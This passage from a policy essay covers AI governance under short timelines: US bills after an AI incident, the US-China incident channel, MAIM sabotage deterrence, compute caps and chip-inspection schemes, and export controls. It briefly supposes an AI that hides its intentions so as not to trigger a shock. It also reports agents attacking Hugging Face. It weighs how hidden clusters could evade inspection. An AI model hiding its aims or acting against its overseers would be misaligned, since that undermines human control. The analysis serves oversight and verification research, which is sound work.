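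But nothing the federal government did in response binds a company. Obernolte and Trahan had drafted their bill before the attack, and it still hasn't passed. A shock can also push a government the wrong way, because officials who mainly conclude from it that AI is powerful may decide that the country has to build it first. Clayton says something close to this about the risk of not being first.

Jurkovic now thinks lobbying Washington is worthwhile only after an incident about ten times as severe. That may be too pessimistic about voluntary measures, but it fits the record on binding ones. Congress has lately moved faster on chips. After a scandal in late October over suspected Chinese espionage around the chipmaker Nvidia, members of both parties pushed within weeks for stricter export controls in the year-end defence bill. They already had bills on chip exports and could attach them to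 the defence bill, a large bill that Congress passes every year.

A shock also has to come early enough for the government to act before takeoff ends. Suppose takeoff lasts six months and the shock is equally likely on any day of it. A government that needs 45 days to pass a law would pass it in time in about 75% of cases. A government that needs a new agency would always be too late if creating one took as long as it did for the Department of Homeland Security, which opened almost 18 months after the 2001 attacks. And if the danger is an AI that hides its intentions, the AI has strong reason to avoid causing a shock at all.

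Legislators in a hurry also tend to pass whatever somebody has already written. If a serious incident happened in the spring of 2027, the FRONTIER Act would be the obvious choice because it already has sponsors in both parties. It would give the government more reports and audits, but no power to stop a training run. The bill that would let the commerce secretary suspend dangerous development goes further. How many votes it has now may matter less than what its supporters can settle before the next incident, such as what evidence would justify a suspension and who would check that a company had complied.

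## The United States and China: the 2026 incident channel and what an agreement would need

An American law that let officials stop a training run would not apply to laboratories in China, and officials who fear coming second treat that as a reason not to slow down. Fear in China could be just as dangerous, because a country that expects another's AI to leave it helpless has to act before that AI exists.

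### Why a lead could start a war

James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) how two governments can go to war even when both would prefer a bargain. One cause is a coming shift in power, because the rising side can't credibly promise not to use its future strength.

Suppose country B would expect to win 40% of whatever is in dispute by fighting country A now, but would lose the equivalent of 25% in the war. Fighting is worth 15% to B. If A's superintelligence would later leave B with 5%, B is better off fighting now. A could offer B a permanent 30%, and both would prefer that to war, but B has no reason to believe A would honor the offer once A no longer had to. A promise to share the benefits of AI later is therefore a weak safeguard. B needs some assurance that A won't get that far ahead, or at least not in secret.

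B also has options short of war. It can steal the model, sabotage the training, or cut its own safeguards to catch up.

Jurkovic's estimate of a 15% chance of nuclear war within ten years, from *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, is one person's judgement, with no calculation behind it. It rests mainly on the tension he expects during takeoff and on Cold War parallels. Besides Cuba, he mentions the Berlin Blockade, during which, he says, the United States threatened the Soviet Union with nuclear war. If causes unrelated to AI contributed 0.5% a year, takeoff alone would have to account for a risk of about 11%.

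Those crises ended without nuclear war, which is somewhat reassuring. But a lead in AI research can't be photographed from the air, as the missiles in Cuba were. A government would also have to believe that superintelligence was close and would be decisive before it risked attacking a nuclear power. Officials may not believe this until late, which makes an early strike less likely but leaves less time for diplomacy.

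### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments on the result. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about SI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue was planned "by November 2026". China's State Council announced the same dialogue and channel but called them an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

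"Super intelligence" is President Trump's new name for AI in general, so the American title doesn't mean that the two governments are discussing AI far beyond human ability. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the name. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing replied that it "respects the US side's wording" and kept using its own. The difference hardly affects an incident channel, but a treaty limiting superintelligence would need a word that didn't also cover chatbots.

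The AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead it, and that they held a first session during the September negotiations. Both are senior and they meet often, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt the AI talks, and the current tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027.

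It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release and of keeping people in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, gave the date of the exchange as 27 November, but there appears to be no public confirmation that the officials met that day.

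Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but it is a weak source for a diplomatic result. Only one specific guardrail is attributed to a named official. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says the leaders agreed that neither country should start a major military operation unless a person takes part in the decision. In its own account, quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, China says more loosely that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

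Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement covers more, but nobody has defined its term "major". It also applies only to military uses of AI, so it does not limit a laboratory that is automating its research.

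### What the incident channel would have to do

Washington and Moscow agreed on their nuclear hotline on 20 June 1963 and had it working 71 days later. The same interval for the AI channel ended on 5 December. In his November speech, Bessent did not say whether the channel was operational, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

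Installing the line is easier than creating the systems and rules needed to use it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments first need domestic systems that make companies report serious incidents. He says they then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably need dedicated technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a runaway cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

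The United States has started on the domestic part, with the Super Intelligence Force planning a reporting system. But if OpenAI's agents had shut down a hospital in Shanghai in July instead of attacking Hugging Face, and OpenAI had been as slow to recognize them, Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing for nine days. During that time, Beijing would have been deciding whether the United States had done it on purpose.

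Beijing would also have to believe the message. Suppose it thinks an attack is equally likely to be deliberate or accidental, and that Washington would claim an accident 90% of the time if it was one and perhaps 60% of the time if it wasn't. The claim would then lower Beijing's estimate of the chance that the attack was deliberate only from 50% to 40%. If Washington also sent logs that it could produce in 90% of real accidents but fake in only 10% of deliberate attacks, the logs alone would lower the estimate from 50% to 10%. Such logs would probably reveal a good deal about the model and the company's systems, and Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

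Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two governments can agree to, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks. His assessment seems fair, since the channel could keep an accident from turning into a war but would not address the shift in power that Fearon describes.

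### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals can restrain each other without a treaty, through what it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. In this account, if a state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, and because every state expects this, none of them tries. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang has since joined Meta.

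Rivals would escalate from spying to secretly corrupting training runs, then to openly attacking data centres' power and cooling with cyberweapons, and finally to bombing the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps known in advance and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one wouldn't look like an attack on the population.

On short timelines, the idea has the great advantage of needing little preparation. States already have spies, hackers and missiles, and they can make the threat without negotiating.

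MAIM's critics mostly doubt that the threat would work when it had to. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the line a state must not cross is too vague and may come too late. If rivals wait until AI is improving itself, they may have only weeks to notice and respond. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, points out that chips and data centres are poor guides to how advanced a project is, and that the extra spying needed to find out could itself cause a crisis. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), three RAND researchers question the comparison with nuclear deterrence, because a nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM requires a state to attack first, based on a guess about a rival's research.

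MAIM also conflicts with another of the conditions, Level 5 security, which is meant to keep the most capable states out of a laboratory. The better that security works, the less a rival can see or sabotage by stealth, and the more the rival would have to rely on missiles.

Each act of sabotage may also delay a project only briefly. If one attack set a project back three months and carried a 2% risk of war, delaying it for ten years would take 40 attacks. The chance of at least one war would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Hendrycks could fairly reply that successful deterrence needs few attacks or none. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, he and Adam Khoja defend the strategy against several of these objections. Even if they are right, a state that holds back under threat has reason to hide its project better, and its rival has no way to confirm that the project has stopped.

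### How a verified limit would work

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work on governance at MIRI, proposed the most detailed alternative, the agreement mentioned earlier. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join.

The agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations, a limit that inspectors can measure, and smaller runs down to 10²² would be monitored. The FRONTIER Act's duties begin at 10²⁶, a hundred times the cap. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Epoch AI's estimate, so the agreement would forbid even a repeat of that run. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

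The countries would then have to find the chips. Under the draft, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100 can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so the time needed to reach the limit depends on the number of chips:

| H100s in a hidden cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years |
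| 100 | 9½ months |
| 10,000 | 3 days |

Counting advanced chips is feasible because few factories can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those used for AI. Inspectors could compare production and sales records with the chips they find in data centres, and use satellite images and electricity records to look for undeclared sites. China's chip factories would have to open their records too.

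Inspectors would still miss some chips. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s and inspectors found 99.9% of them, 20,000 would remain hidden. Those could pass the limit in a day and a half and reach 10²⁶ operations in about five months. But the chips, servers and cooling would draw close to 30 megawatts, and the project would need many skilled people who all kept quiet. A secret programme is possible, but the longer it ran, the more chances spies and whistleblowers would have to expose it.

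Checking what the declared chips do is harder. The crudest option is to turn them off. Inspectors could also cut the fast connections between small groups of chips, so that each group could still run existing models but the groups could not train a large one together. If countries want to keep using the chips freely, they need records of what the chips do. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save fingerprints of the weights they are working on. The developer would give inspectors a transcript of its training, and they would rerun parts of that training to see whether the fingerprints match.

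Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden run used 5% of the chips in a data centre, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of them, however large the data centre was. This works only if the owner can't alter the records, and here the owner may be a state. Current training methods also make a forbidden run harder to recognise, because reinforcement learning uses much of its computing power to run the model, which looks a lot like serving customers.

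In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. They stress that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced a determined attacker.

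| Task | Available now | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Find large data centres | Satellites, electricity and customs records, spies | Better detection of small or buried sites |
| Count chips | Factory and sales records, inspections, seals | Chips that prove where they are despite tampering |
| Check their use | Shutdown, cut connections, inspectors on site | Secure logs and monitors that don't leak secrets |
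| Stop forbidden research | Interviews, audits, whistleblowers | Hardware offers little help |

How long the agreement lasts may depend on the last task. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after five years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. The countries would have to keep lowering the limit or suppress much of the research, and research leaves few traces inspectors can see.

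### How long verification and a treaty take

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if countries implemented it today. This is compatible with what Baker and colleagues say about unfinished technology, because more intrusive inspections can make up for missing tools. If foreign officials live in a country's data centres, the chips there don't need to be tamper-proof. Few governments would allow this, since the officials might steal secrets.

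Less intrusive checking will take years. Monitoring devices would have to withstand the state that hosts them, which is about as hard as level 5 security. The SL5 Task Force's target for that is 2028 or 2029. New chips take even longer to matter because the old ones remain in use. If chips with suitable features go on sale in two years and the world's AI computing power doubles every year, older chips would still provide a quarter of that power two years after the new ones go on sale. With a preparation time of 48 months, the formula used earlier gives a 16% chance of being ready if the median arrival is 18 months away, and 89% if it is 24 years away.

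Negotiations also take time, though some have been remarkably fast. The table counts from the start of formal talks until each agreement took effect.

| Agreement | Main means of checking | Months | Median arrival in 18 months | Median arrival in 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Detection from a distance | 3 | 89% | 99% |
| New START, 2011 | Inspections, building on an earlier treaty | 21 | 45% | 95% |
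| SALT I, 1972 | Satellites | 35 | 26% | 92% |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | New on-site inspections | 78 | 5% | 83% |

The test ban is less encouraging than it looks, because it followed years of failed talks. Negotiators finished quickly once they left out underground tests, which they couldn't reliably detect from abroad. An AI agreement might also be quick to negotiate if it covered only what each side can already see, such as new giant data centres. That agreement would slow growth in computing power but not restrict existing chips or better algorithms, so a laboratory with enough of both could go through takeoff without breaking it.

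### Export controls: a longer lead and a harder agreement

China may buy no chip more advanced than Nvidia's H200, and only under licence. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s while it builds its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its controls to target Chinese firms that use American chips in other countries' data centres. CNA reports that shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences, though companies based in the United States are exempt.

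A longer American lead would give American developers more time for safety work. In the racing model described earlier, a leader six months ahead, with enmity of 0.5 and 24 months of safety work to do, faces a 50% risk of disaster. If controls extended the lead to nine months and changed nothing else, the risk would fall to 25%. But if they also raised enmity to 0.8, the risk would rise slightly, to 53%.

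There is some reason to expect hostility. China promised countermeasures against the November rule. When the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in 2025, China responded within weeks with sweeping controls on rare earths, and both governments then shelved their measures. CNA quotes Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit as saying that the MATCH Act, a bill that would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, is likely to be a "pretty big red line" for China.

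Chip controls both help and hinder verification. They leave China with fewer advanced chips to count, and because China wants them lifted, Washington could offer that in return for inspections. So far it hasn't tried. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the September proposal left chip controls out. But the longer the controls last, the more of China's chips will come from factories whose output foreigners can't see, and smuggling hides chips too. The case for controls as a way to gain a year or so is good, but it is weaker if nobody uses the year to negotiate.

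### The British compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group's members to agree on an AI compact. He told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was nearing a dangerous tipping point. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter in which the AI Security Institute told him it had found "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

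The plan has four parts, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*:

- people can detect problems in AI systems and intervene;
- developers disclose risks and report incidents;
- independent experts assess how well companies manage those risks;
- the public benefits, for example through science and medicine.

It doesn't try to stop AI development, and so far it is only a British proposal, as Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* points out. The Institute is due to publish draft technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. A Greek account of Politico's reporting, enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, expects Burnham to make no substantial move there and to start private talks instead.

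Leaders would sign the compact at a summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, the same month that Jurkovic's window for a useful pause closes. Burnham admits that the world can't wait until the summit to act. Many of the standards could be useful earlier if companies or other governments adopted them on their own.

Getting American and Chinese consent is the larger obstacle. Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His government also skipped the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg and declined to join its declaration, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. China is more open to common rules. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called in October for "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development,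 governance* (2026). But Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main forum, as a spokesperson said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### Could a treaty come in time?

One reason for hope is that few people have to agree. Most frontier development takes place in two countries, on chips from a few factories. Trump and Xi have met three times this year and expect to meet again in Miami. CNA reports that despite his speech in Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules and would work on them together. Neither government gains anything if its own laboratories lose control of an AI. Jurkovic, who is not an optimist, still gives a sane global agreement a chance of more than 20%.

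But the politics may soon get worse. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects a more "tit-for-tat" relationship after the new Congress meets in January. The economist Guo Shan thinks the Nvidia scandal has probably reduced the chance of AI safety talks, because Beijing sees the Americans fighting among themselves and doesn't know whom to talk to. A formal treaty also needs 67 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats. The president could sign an executive agreement without Senate approval, but the next president could drop it.

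Whether a government would gain from an agreement depends largely on how dangerous it thinks the race is. Suppose the leading country thinks it has an 80% chance of winning an unrestrained race if there is no disaster, and values winning at 1 and losing or disaster at 0. If it thinks the chance of disaster is 10%, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A safe agreement that gives it half the benefits is worth 0.5, so it races. If it thinks the chance of disaster is 40%, racing is worth 0.48, and it should sign. The trailing country would gain from the same agreement at a much lower level of danger, unless it believed it was about to overtake the leader.

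This is why evidence about the danger, such as METR's report or the British Institute's letter, could do more for an agreement than another summit. But that evidence could arrive too late. A government that became convinced of the danger midway through a six-month takeoff would have no time to negotiate an ordinary treaty. It would have time only for an emergency halt, in which both countries shut down their largest data centres and admitted each other's inspectors.

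Such a halt would be crude, but much of the preparation can start before the two countries agree to it. Each country can register its own chips, make its companies report where they train models, and recruit technical inspectors. It can also use its own data centres to test whether inspectors can tell an idle cluster from a busy one. None of this requires trusting the other side, and most of it would help with domestic regulation even if the two countries never signed an agreement.
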